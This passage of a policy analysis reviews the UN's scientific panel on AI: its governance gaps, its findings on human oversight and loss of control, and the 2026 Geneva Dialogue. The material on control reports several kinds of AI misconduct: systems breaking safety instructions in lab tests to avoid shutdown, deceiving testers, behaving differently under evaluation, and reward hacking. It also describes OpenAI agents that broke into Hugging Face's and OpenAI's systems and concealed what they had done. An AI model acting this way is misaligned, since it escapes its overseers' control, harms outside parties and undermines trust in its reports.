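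Readers may give a brief the same authority as a full report. A government might rewrite its rules for AI agents after reading a brief, even if only a few panel members had examined the evidence closely. The panel could easily reduce this risk by stating on each brief who drafted it, who reviewed it and how many members approved it.

### What the panel has published about itself

Most of these problems arose because the negotiators in August 2025 did not write rules of procedure or say who should, so the panel's own leaders had to do it. Oweke, who took part in those negotiations, calls this "a tall order" for 40 people who live far apart and mostly don't know how the UN works. He also sees an advantage, because the panel is free to design its own methods.

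The panel clearly has procedures now, because Bengio described them to the Assembly. But by early December 2026, ten months after Britain asked for a public rulebook, the panel had apparently not published one. Critics could hold the panel to a public rulebook, and future members would inherit it. In writing one, the panel could draw on the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that Britain commissioned after the Bletchley summit and that Bengio also chairs. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page includes a set of principles and procedures for that project.

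The members' declarations of interests do not appear to be public either. In late September the UN's page about the members had a short biography of each and no declarations. The models that Tucker and colleagues suggest for the panel include the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization, which discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing a full declaration for every member and setting up a permanent committee that could tell a member to withdraw from a discussion. This criticism does not come from people who want the panel to fail, since Dignum sat on the advisory body that first proposed it.

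The issue became more pressing on 25 September, when Byline Times, a British news outlet, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work it assesses. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the investigation, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). A conflict of interest does not show that anyone changed a finding, and the resolution was written on the assumption that some members would have conflicts. But it is worse for the panel when a journalist reveals such ties than when the panel publishes them itself. Publishing the declarations would take very little effort and would let readers judge for themselves whether a member's interests had affected a chapter.

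## What the panel has found about human control

In New Delhi, Guterres called for human oversight of every high-stakes decision, so that a person would have the last word on matters such as a loan or a court case. The panel has studied this kind of oversight, as well as the harder problem of losing control of AI systems. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first thematic brief, defines "loss of control" as cases where people cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system.

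In this section, "oversight" means a person's power over a decision and "control" means people's power over a system, because either can exist without the other. A bank that uses a simple scoring program for loans has complete control of it, since the program only calculates a number and staff can switch it off at any time. But if the loan officers accept every score without reading the file, the bank has no real oversight. Now suppose that a traveller must approve everything her AI agent buys. She can only judge what the agent shows her. If it does other things out of her sight, she has lost control of it, even though approving every purchase looks like strict oversight.

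Overseeing an agent therefore depends on being able to control it, which was hardly an issue with the scoring program. In its report of 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called agents a "step change" for governance because they act in the world and can cause harm without any identifiable person taking part in the decision.

### Why a human reviewer may not help

The panel's main finding about human oversight is that nobody has yet made it a measurable requirement. Many rules call for oversight but don't specify whether a person must be able to intervene, whether the action must be reversible, or who is accountable for it. The gap widens when AI agents direct other agents, because a person may then see only the last step. The difficulty remains even where legislators have written oversight into law. One of the panel's sources is a legal commentary on Article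 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems.

The panel also found that placing a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the results. A reviewer who agrees with the system nearly every time has little reason to look closely at the next case. The panel notes that people can trust unreliable systems too much, and it cites a study of colonoscopy that raised the possibility that doctors lose some of their own skill after working with AI. If the same thing happened to loan officers, the bank's reviewers would get worse at reviewing loans.

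The panel thinks people should concentrate on tasks that involve high uncertainty, a lot of context or ethical judgement, and on work that no machine can check yet. This is sensible, though it comes close to a recommendation. The panel's view rests on a single 2026 paper on designing oversight, which appears to be co-written by Qinghua Lu, a panel member. Scientists often cite their own work in assessments, and doing so is not improper. But psychologists have run experiments for decades on how well people catch a machine's mistakes, and the panel could make a much better case by using them in its full report.

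### 10,000 refusals a day

A hypothetical example shows what measurable oversight would involve. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses 10,000 loan applications a day, and the bank promises a human review of each refusal. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 333 hours a day, which would require about 42 people working eight hours without a break. In two minutes, a reviewer can check that the form is complete and perhaps that the income matches the payslip, but she can't phone the employer. The bank could still truthfully tell a regulator that a human reviews every refusal.

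To show that its 42 reviewers can intervene, the bank would have to give them the file, the reasons for the score and the authority to overturn it without asking a manager. It would also have to test them, for example by slipping 100 refusals it knows to be wrong into the daily pile and counting how many they overturn. Overturning 90 would show that the review works, and overturning only 5 would show that it does very little.

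Reversibility concerns what happens to the borrower after a mistake. A bank can easily reopen an application a week later if it has kept the file and can still lend the money, but that doesn't help a borrower who has already lost the house she wanted. The bank would need a deadline for correcting mistakes before the harm becomes permanent, perhaps 48 hours for a mortgage, and would have to correct any record of the refusal it had sent to other lenders. Where no deadline is short enough, the review has to happen before the bank sends the refusal letter.

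Accountability requires records and a person who is responsible. If a bank uses one AI agent to collect a loan applicant's documents, another to calculate the score and a third to write the letter, it needs records that show where an error came in and which employee approved the arrangement. The applicant needs someone who can explain a refusal, and either the bank or its supplier has to pay for any damage. In July, the panel called for similar records that connect each claim an AI system generates to reliable evidence, and for explicit criteria for when an agent must hand a decision to a person.

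The bank could follow the panel's advice and have people read only the 500 refusals the system is least certain about. At 20 minutes each, the work would take 167 hours, half as long as before, and each doubtful case would get ten times as much time. But because the system picks the cases, reviewers would miss any refusal that is confident but wrong, so the bank should also check a random sample of the other 9,500.

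### No reliable method of control

The panel wrote in July that reliable methods for keeping control of autonomous systems are lacking. It also reported that, in laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. In its view, nobody has found a way to ensure that agents behave as intended, do not deceive their testers and remain controllable as their abilities grow.

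In New Delhi, Guterres asked for "less hype, less fear", according to SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). The panel's wording is narrower than some of the coverage. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story, said the panel had warned that there are no guarantees against catastrophic harm. In the report, the sentence about guarantees concerns agents that violate instructions, which an agent could do by deleting the wrong file. The panel separately warned that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it did not say how likely this was.

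The panel's governance chapter supports its claim that control methods are underdeveloped by citing *Corrigibility*, a 2015 theoretical paper by Soares and colleagues about designing an AI system that would let people correct it or switch it off. The paper is an odd choice of evidence because it came out seven years before ChatGPT. It helps explain why the problem is hard, but it cannot show which methods work on the systems of 2026. The panel's conclusion is probably right, and events that summer made it more plausible, but a reader could not confirm it from this paper.

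Loss of control is also missing from the panel's list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The list includes productivity, jobs, engineered pathogens and the environment. The panel calls these examples, so the omission may mean little. Still, by September the panel was saying that nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance of the worst outcomes, and that uncertainty would have been an obvious one to list.

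### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. The panel calls this the evidence dilemma and cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), from the separate assessment that Bengio chairs. Three other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran, also co-wrote that report, so agreement between the two bodies partly reflects their shared membership.

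To illustrate the problem, the panel writes that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it, and it usually reports the length at which a system succeeds half the time. The panel's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months in earlier years and 4.6 months since October 2024.

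Task length grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after the first, and at these rates the tasks will be about 2.7 to 5.7 times as long by then. Task length measures ability rather than control, but it affects control in practice. If an agent reports to a person only when it has finished a task, each doubling means it does about twice as much work between checks.

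The panel predicted in July that, if the trend continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. As of early December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person at least a day, so the lower end of that forecast has already come true. The panel also had to rely on some results that were already out of date. In tests of AI research work, for example, agents had beaten human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. The panel warned readers to treat these results as a minimum because models had improved since.

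The evidence about control changed even faster. OpenAI's agents were breaking into other computer systems while the panel was finishing its report, and the panel could not have known. According to a timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later, when the report was three weeks old, that its agents were responsible.

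Governments should not always regulate early, though. A government that acts on weak evidence may ban something useful, or require a safeguard that does not work and then stop looking for a better one. But some measures produce the missing evidence. If companies have to report accidents, for example, regulators learn what goes wrong without first having to decide what to forbid. The panel notes that providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, and that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep incident databases. The panel's description of the dilemma as "serious but not insurmountable" seems fair.

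### Why safety tests depend on developers

Companies hold much of the missing evidence. According to the panel, developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Some laws require disclosure, but the public still depends largely on the companies' goodwill. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine. Leading developers have begun to hold back models they consider too dangerous, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

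Outsiders cannot solve this just by running public tests. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or it may score so high that the test can no longer distinguish it from a better model. On GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, the best models answered about 95 per cent of questions correctly by the time of the July report.

A worse problem for tests of control is that models may recognise a test and behave differently during it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model can follow an instruction during a test and violate it in ordinary use, whereas it cannot fake the ability to solve an equation. *AI Deception*, a brief from another UN body, the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, distinguishes deception from ordinary mistakes by defining it as misleading others about what a system knows, intends or can do. The board also concluded that the tools for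 detecting and controlling deception were not keeping pace.

Researchers have outlined better methods, but some require more access to the models. For instance, researchers can train a second program to look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal calculations, but only if they can see those calculations. For closed models, the company decides who can. Researchers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The panel considers this promising but warns that the written reasoning has to match what the model is actually doing.

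The panel relies on companies' figures too, sometimes without making that clear. It reported that AI developers use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, and that this makes loss of control more likely because the systems help to build their successors. Its source is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, so the panel should have named Google instead of writing about "AI developers" in general.

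### More than 40 kinds of instrument

The panel found over 40 kinds of governance instrument in use, ranging from binding laws to technical standards, codes of ethics and voluntary promises by developers. Most are at the corporate level, and their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some have no means of measurement, and others record only inputs, such as money and training.

A company can easily count the employees who took its course on responsible AI. To find out whether the course prevented any harm, it would need to know how many harmful decisions its systems made before and after, and ideally compare itself with a similar company that had no course. Few companies collect such figures, and those with bad results have little reason to publish them. The invented bank could report that it completed 10,000 reviews, or it could report how many of the planted errors its reviewers caught,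 but only the second figure would help show whether borrowers are better off.

The panel warns that governance without measurement may become symbolic. It found little evidence that the 40 kinds of instrument either work or fail, and it lists their effectiveness among the gaps in its knowledge. It has named this as a possible topic for a thematic brief. Ministers would probably learn more from such a brief than from another count of instruments.

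### Who made the system, and who controls it

Two weeks after the July report, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the panel's definition of AI. He compared it with three earlier definitions and found that mention of the people who build the systems had gradually disappeared.

| Definition of an AI system | Where its objectives come from | Its autonomy |
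|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define them | People design it in |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit", with no mention of humans | Varies between systems |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit", with no mention of humans | People design it in |
| UN panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Varies between systems |

In the panel's description, AI systems "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere" and thinks that governments will copy the omission into their policies. One of his examples is the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He replies that companies trained the chatbots in a way that strengthened the habit, and then released them. But he approves of one line in which the panel calls design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm.

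That line is less of an exception than he suggests. The panel also wrote that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable" and traced it to developers' choices. It reported that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio overstates his case when he says that the people responsible are "effectively absent". His criticism is better supported for the workers who label data and moderate content, whom the panel barely mentions.

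He is also right that the panel's definition leaves out human-defined objectives, though this may matter less than he fears. The EU's legal definition of an AI system leaves them out too, yet the same law puts extensive duties on "providers", the companies that develop the systems. A government that borrowed the panel's definition could do the same.

Whether developers choose the behaviour of their systems matters more for human control. Salvaggio accuses the panel of mistaking engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour. But he also describes sycophancy as a byproduct of a business model, which implies that nobody set out to make it. A company can be fully responsible for behaviour that its engineers did not intend and may not know how to remove.

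Another criticism concerns which people have control. The panel warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the panel nevertheless promotes the rapid spread of AI through private investment, which would make this dependence worse. McNeil points out that a country can build its own data centres and still need Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models.

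McNeil faults the panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control. The General Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy, so this is a complaint about its mandate. Still, the panel wrote that Guterres's Global Fund on AI "may help", so it could also have set out the case for and against other ways of reducing dependence.

The panel discussed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A country that uses such a model can keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot cut off its access. For the same reason, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or intervene when someone misuses it. Greater national control can therefore weaken control over the technology as a whole, and the panel does not claim to know whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

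### The September brief

The panel discussed human control again in its September brief on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Between May and July, during cybersecurity training and tests, the agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems, and no human directed the individual steps. Hugging Face said at the time that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, Scientific American reported. The company had found no evidence of changes to its public models but was still checking whether the breach had affected partners' or customers' data.

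Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control:

- a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended
- the capability to pursue it
- an environment that allows it

All three, he said, had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, explains how training can produce misaligned goals. Developers reward a system for good results, but they can only reward what they measure. A system may learn to score well without doing the job, much as a student might memorise last year's exam paper. Researchers call this reward hacking. A system may also learn to interfere with the scoring itself, like a student who changes the marks in the teacher's book, which researchers call reward tampering.

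If loss of control needs all three conditions, then removing any one of them should prevent it. Companies compete to make their agents more capable, so they are unlikely to limit those capabilities, and nobody can yet verify an agent's goals, which leaves the environment as the condition to change. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) follows this reasoning and concentrates on what people use an AI system for and where they run it, because researchers understand so little about how a model's own capabilities and tendencies contribute. This approach would also suit someone who doubts that AI systems have goals in any interesting sense.

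The panel drew two lessons from the incident. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not improving as fast as the agents. The second, which the panel considered more serious, was that agents trained with current methods can end up pursuing their own goals, knowingly breaking safety instructions and hiding what they have done. Faster work on the usual safeguards may then not be enough, because an agent that understands a safeguard can plan around it. The panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

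That is a lot to conclude from this incident. "Unravelling" suggests that sound safeguards are failing, but by the panel's own account the people in charge had neglected basic ones. The incident shows that weak safeguards failed against capable agents, but it cannot show how well strong ones would have worked.

The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It pointed out that ending this incident does not prove that humans could stop a more capable system, and that uncertainty about the danger is not evidence of safety. By contrast, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that has treated loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, wrote that it could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The panel was right not to give such a range, since it had no method for calculating one.

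Bengio also said that this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals. According to 80,000 Hours, two other AI companies disclosed incidents of their own after OpenAI did, again without significant damage. These disclosures make it harder to blame the incidents on one company's mistakes, but they do not show how common such behaviour is, because outsiders do not know how many similar tests ended without trouble. The panel acknowledges part of this difficulty, saying that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

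The panel based its account of the case on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research. It calls METR's work independent, but OpenAI, whose conduct was at issue, had engaged METR. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the review was meant to be brief and cover a specific set of questions. METR had been explicit that it was not a full investigation of the causes. The engagement and the narrow scope do not make METR's findings wrong, but they matter because METR was the panel's main outside source.

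The panel also looked to aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity for examples of incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. It presented these as options for governments without recommending any. Qinghua Lu warned that such practices may not be enough as agents become more autonomous and harder to monitor. She argued for checking the AI and the system around it together.

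### Negligence or misalignment?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), two of whom had already criticised the July report, replied sharply to the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel presented OpenAI's carelessness as a technical mystery, when the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. If a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces any rules, they say, a harmful shortcut becomes the logical route.

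Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel writes about agents. The panel compared the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in humans, and wrote that some agents had willingly risked their own reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that what the agents write only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context, so nobody should read it as a record of intentions.

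The panel had anticipated some of this. It called the overlooked security practices the "default interpretation" of the incident. It explained in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour results from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and access. The panel also discussed civil liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes. It noted that a court would have to establish what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that the losses might be larger than any one company could pay.

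So the panel did include negligence. The critics' complaint about emphasis is stronger, because the panel put misalignment and loss of control in the brief's title and described misalignment as the graver concern. They are also right to ask for caution with the agents' written reasoning. The panel itself had warned in July that such reasoning is useful only if it is faithful. But an agent that breaks into another company's computers is a problem for that company whether or not the agent has intentions, so people can worry about it without settling that question.

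Negligence and misalignment explain different parts of the incident, which resolves much of the dispute. Poor security explains how the agents were able to break in, but not why they tried. The critics argue that a badly designed task made a harmful shortcut logical. This is close to what AI researchers call reward hacking, which the panel treats as a form of misalignment. Attributing the harm to an agent's goals doesn't have to excuse its maker, just as a dog's owner can be liable when the dog bites someone.

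Saxe, a security researcher interviewed by Scientific American, accepted parts of both accounts. He thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. He also expected people to look back on the incident as an "inflection point", because models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

The two sides still disagree about what to do. If poor security was the main cause, ordinary precautions would prevent most such incidents, and liability would give companies a reason to take them. If current training tends to produce agents that work around safeguards, a careful company could have the same trouble, and the threat of a lawsuit would not help its engineers work out how to avoid it. An experiment could help decide between these views. Researchers could put the same agents in a well-secured environment, give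 them a legitimate way to finish the task and see whether they still broke the rules. They could then change the training and repeat the test. They would need the developer's permission to test unreleased models.

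## How the panel's findings reach governments

The panel's July report estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, UN News reported. Five days later, Saudi Arabia's communications minister told the Dialogue in Geneva that two countries held 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. He named no source, according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening session, but he had probably added the panel's two figures together or heard from someone who had. He also left out that the estimate covers only the largest supercomputers. The Dialogue's co-chairs then omitted the figure from their four areas of "emerging convergence", as the UN Innovation Network lists them. They mention "persistent divides" in computing power, data and skills, but name neither country.

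No one was required to act on the figure at any of these stages. Only the last step in the table below can create an obligation, and it happens outside the UN.

| Step | Who acts | What results | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The panel | An annual report or thematic brief | Nobody |
| Questions in the General Assembly, up to twice a year | The panel's co-chairs and national delegations | Statements and answers | Nobody |
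| The Dialogue, once a year | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | A summary by the Dialogue's own co-chairs | Nobody |
| A national decision | A government, parliament or regulator | A law, a standard, a budget or nothing | Whoever that country's law covers |

Delegations also had little time to read the report, which came out on a Wednesday, five days before the Dialogue opened. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put its executive summary online in the UN's six official languages, but its page lists the full report only in English and French. An official who reads only Spanish or Arabic would have had to rely on the summary or a machine translation.

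### The Assembly's questions on 19 June

The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, briefed the Assembly twelve days before they published the report, so delegates asked about a text they had not seen. According to the United Nations transcript, about 35 delegations spoke, and the United States was not among them. The meeting was informal and produced no resolution.

Governments disagreed about what they wanted from the panel. China hoped the report's recommendations would be "practical, effective, and actionable", and Kenya and the Philippines also looked forward to recommendations. India had signed up to the developing countries' joint statement, which also asked for recommendations, but in its own statement it warned the panel against becoming "a forum for political negotiation or policy prescription". Russia wanted a politically neutral report, but it also asked what steps people should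 take to keep AI under human oversight, a question that is hard to answer without making recommendations.

Bengio told them that the panel would recommend nothing. Ressa, asked about policies, said: "Actually, that's your job."

In its written statement, the EU (2026) accepted this limit, noting that the panel "is not a regulatory body and will not set rules", and asked how the panel would tell governments that its evidence clearly called for action. Britain asked almost the same question. Bengio gave his most useful answer later in the session, when he said that the panel could describe what is at stake. Some risks have very high stakes and others are manageable, and governments can weigh them accordingly. This seems workable, because the panel can explain how serious a risk is without telling governments what to do.

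The EU also suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs:

- recent developments in AI
- the environment
- human rights due diligence, meaning how companies check for harm to people's rights
- education
- the labour market
- children
- cybersecurity
- malicious use by groups other than states
- AI's contribution to development and well-being

Governments can propose topics for briefs, but the panel chooses them. Ressa said the panel had discussed briefs on the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work, and two of these topics overlapped with the EU's list. Events then changed the order. The September brief was about OpenAI's agents, which at least involved cybersecurity, and the November brief on building AI capacity was closer to what developing countries had been asking for.

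The EU also asked the panel which misuse of its findings would worry it most. Neither co-chair answered that day. The Saudi minister's 90 per cent figure was a harmless example of how a finding can lose its caveats, but a government could just as easily strip them from a finding about job losses or cyberattacks.

### What the Dialogue is for

The Assembly set up the Dialogue "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", and to hold open and inclusive discussions, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Its mandate does not include negotiating rules. Each session lasts up to two days and takes place alongside other UN conferences in Geneva or New York, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

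Two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chaired the first session. According to the ITU, Tammsaar said the session should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", presumably a reference to the 1945 San Francisco conference where governments founded the UN.

Brookings reported that the preparations took six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power they lack. Most other groups put safety first. If the Dialogue follows its member states, it will spend more time on access to AI than on the loss of control that worries Bengio.

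The format left no room for bargaining. Ministers and ambassadors had three minutes each, heads of state and groups of countries had five, and the microphones cut off automatically. Even at three minutes each, one speech from every delegation would have taken over eight hours. Separate discussions covered four themes: opportunities, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. According to the UN programme, the organisers hoped to collect "possible priority actions" from these discussions for the co-chairs' summary.

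### Who went to Geneva

According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, 163 countries sent delegations, though Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations, the UN's full membership, were taking this step together. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, while other counts exceed 4,000 participants.

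The United States took part, but at a low level. Estonia sent its president and China its industry minister, while the American speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office that Kratsios runs. Brookings reported that she emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and uses of the technology that preserve liberty. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Washington spoke out against the Dialogue around the time of its launch in September 2025. By June 2026 a State Department official saw some value in coordinating on real-world harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Taking part carried little risk for the United States, even though it opposed the forum, because nothing said there could bind it.

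### Where governments disagreed

The Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". It wanted its members to have a say in how the world develops and governs AI, as well as access to the finished products. It asked governments to make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, to start using the voluntary financing options Guterres had set out, and to connect the Dialogue's discussions to practical results. This was consistent with its position in August 2025, when the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue. According to the United Nations' record, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, said then that its flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its priorities.

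China backed these demands and added some of its own. Its minister called the UN the main channel for global AI governance, said every country had an equal right to develop AI, and promoted Chinese open-source models as a cheap way to start. In June the Chinese delegate had told the Assembly that the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain". Jia Guide, a Chinese ambassador, has defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This is clearly a criticism of American pressure on countries to avoid Chinese technology.

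China is also building its own forum. Brookings reported that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. China can sincerely support the UN and still want an alternative in which it has more influence. Smaller states are hedging too. El Salvador, which co-chaired the UN's Dialogue, had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, and its vice president mentioned this proudly in Geneva.

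The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, put the science first, asking for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warning against a race to the bottom. In June the EU had told the Assembly that it wanted multilateral cooperation centred on the UN, and it had pressed the panel harder than most about conflicts of interest. It had also favoured a Dialogue in which companies, academics and campaigners speak alongside governments.

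Some leaders wanted more than discussion. Luc Frieden, Luxembourg's prime minister, said that where voluntary principles fall short, "we must be prepared to establish binding international rules", but his example was military AI, which the Dialogue does not cover. Eswatini's prime minister called for rules that national and supranational authorities could enforce. Such rules are close to what Kratsios rejected in New Delhi.

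Most of the opening day's speakers did not ask for anything like a central regulator. Kenya's minister said that "interoperability is not uniformity", and Costa Rica's said that interoperability must not oblige countries to adopt the same laws. Cambodia's wanted governance that enables AI's potential instead of constraining it. In June the Arab Group had insisted on each state's sovereign right to set its own AI policy. A government can want a UN forum and still be protective of its own powers. The UN appeals to many developing countries partly because each has a vote there.

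### The co-chairs' summary

The Co-Chairs' Summary is the lasting record of Geneva. In UN practice, chairs write such summaries on their own authority, and governments neither negotiate nor sign them. López and Tammsaar therefore reported where they saw views converging, which does not mean that governments agreed.

Guterres and various speakers called for a global governance system, but the Dialogue had no procedure for making such a call itself. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) nonetheless described the Dialogue as having made one.

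Two of the four areas of convergence, on AI's promise and on the gap between countries, were uncontroversial. There was less agreement on the third, that everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reports that the Group of 77 and China's statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. It reports that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, and concludes that a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions".

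That may be a little strong, because leaving a subject out of a three-minute speech is not the same as opposing it. Uruguay read the bloc's statement, which did not mention human rights, but included them in its own. A bloc of 134 countries can only include what all its members will accept, so the omission probably reflects its most reluctant members. Still, agreeing that governments must "consider" rights does not settle what happens when rights conflict with something else they want.

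The fourth area was that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform". A platform where governments meet has much less power than an authority that governs them, so even the United States might accept the phrase.

Participants in a Brookings discussion later that month were fairly positive about the Geneva meeting. Several thought the panel's report had moved the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and more than one saw the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape the subject. Others found the discussion in Geneva too abstract.

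### The Security Council

The Security Council is the UN body that could turn a finding into an obligation for every member state. The Assembly's resolution directs the panel's work to the Dialogue and the Assembly instead, though the Council can invite any expert to brief it. The Council discussed frontier models on 23 September, two days after the panel issued its brief on OpenAI's agents.

The timing was good, but the Center on International Cooperation reported that the United States and China were at odds in the Security Council. Each can veto a resolution, so binding rules on frontier models would need both countries to at least acquiesce. Kratsios's opposition matters here because a Council resolution is the route with the most legal force and the one Washington can most easily block.

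### From a speech to a law

National governments can use the panel's work however they like. In Geneva, Frieden said the report would help political leaders make the right choices. The Group of 77 and China said it confirmed concerns that developing countries had raised all along, and cited its findings on the concentration of computing power and expertise. This was a fair use of the report, but governments usually find it easy to quote evidence for what they already believe. It would be more impressive if a government changed its position because of a finding it disliked.

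A law, technical standard or regulator's guidance that cited the panel would be firmer evidence of influence than a speech. Even so, the panel's contribution could be hard to establish. It summarises existing research, so an official might read the report, look up the original study and cite only that. Governments may also reach the same policy independently. For example, G7 leaders called for safer digital spaces for children in mid-June, two weeks before the panel published anything on the subject.

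It is hard to predict a government's laws from its support for the panel. The EU, which supports the panel, completed a package this summer that postpones the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Brookings. Those obligations include human oversight, and the panel had just criticised governments for failing to define it in measurable terms. The Commission had proposed the package before the panel had any members, so the EU was not ignoring the panel. Legislators work to their own timetable, and in this case they were also under pressure to make compliance easier for companies.

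The panel could make the most difference in countries that have few experts of their own. Britain has a government institute that tests advanced models, but Uganda's delegate told the Assembly in June that developing countries lack even the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate them. Morocco's delegate said that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. For a ministry in that position, an independent summary may replace information from those companies, which would be a benefit even if no law ever cites the summary.

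### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, immediately before or after the UN's yearly forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed two new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. In June, South Korea had asked the panel to establish exactly where there is a case for global governance of AI, and why. It is good that a co-chair's government asked this, because the question allows for the possibility that some problems don't call for global governance.

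The meeting will receive the panel's first full annual report and could produce common understandings that governments endorse, which the Geneva meeting did not. The session will coincide with the review of the Global Digital Compact, and the Dialogue's future may depend on it. Although the UN describes the Dialogue as a yearly event, participants in the Brookings discussion noted that its current mandate covers only one more session. The Dialogue, which the Assembly created to hear the panel's members, could therefore end before their terms expire in February 2029.

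## Why the United States rejects global governance of AI

Kratsios said in New Delhi that the Trump administration had rejected global governance of AI "many times", but it had first rejected it outright only five months earlier. Previous American administrations, including Trump's first, had helped write several international agreements on AI.

### The earlier refusals

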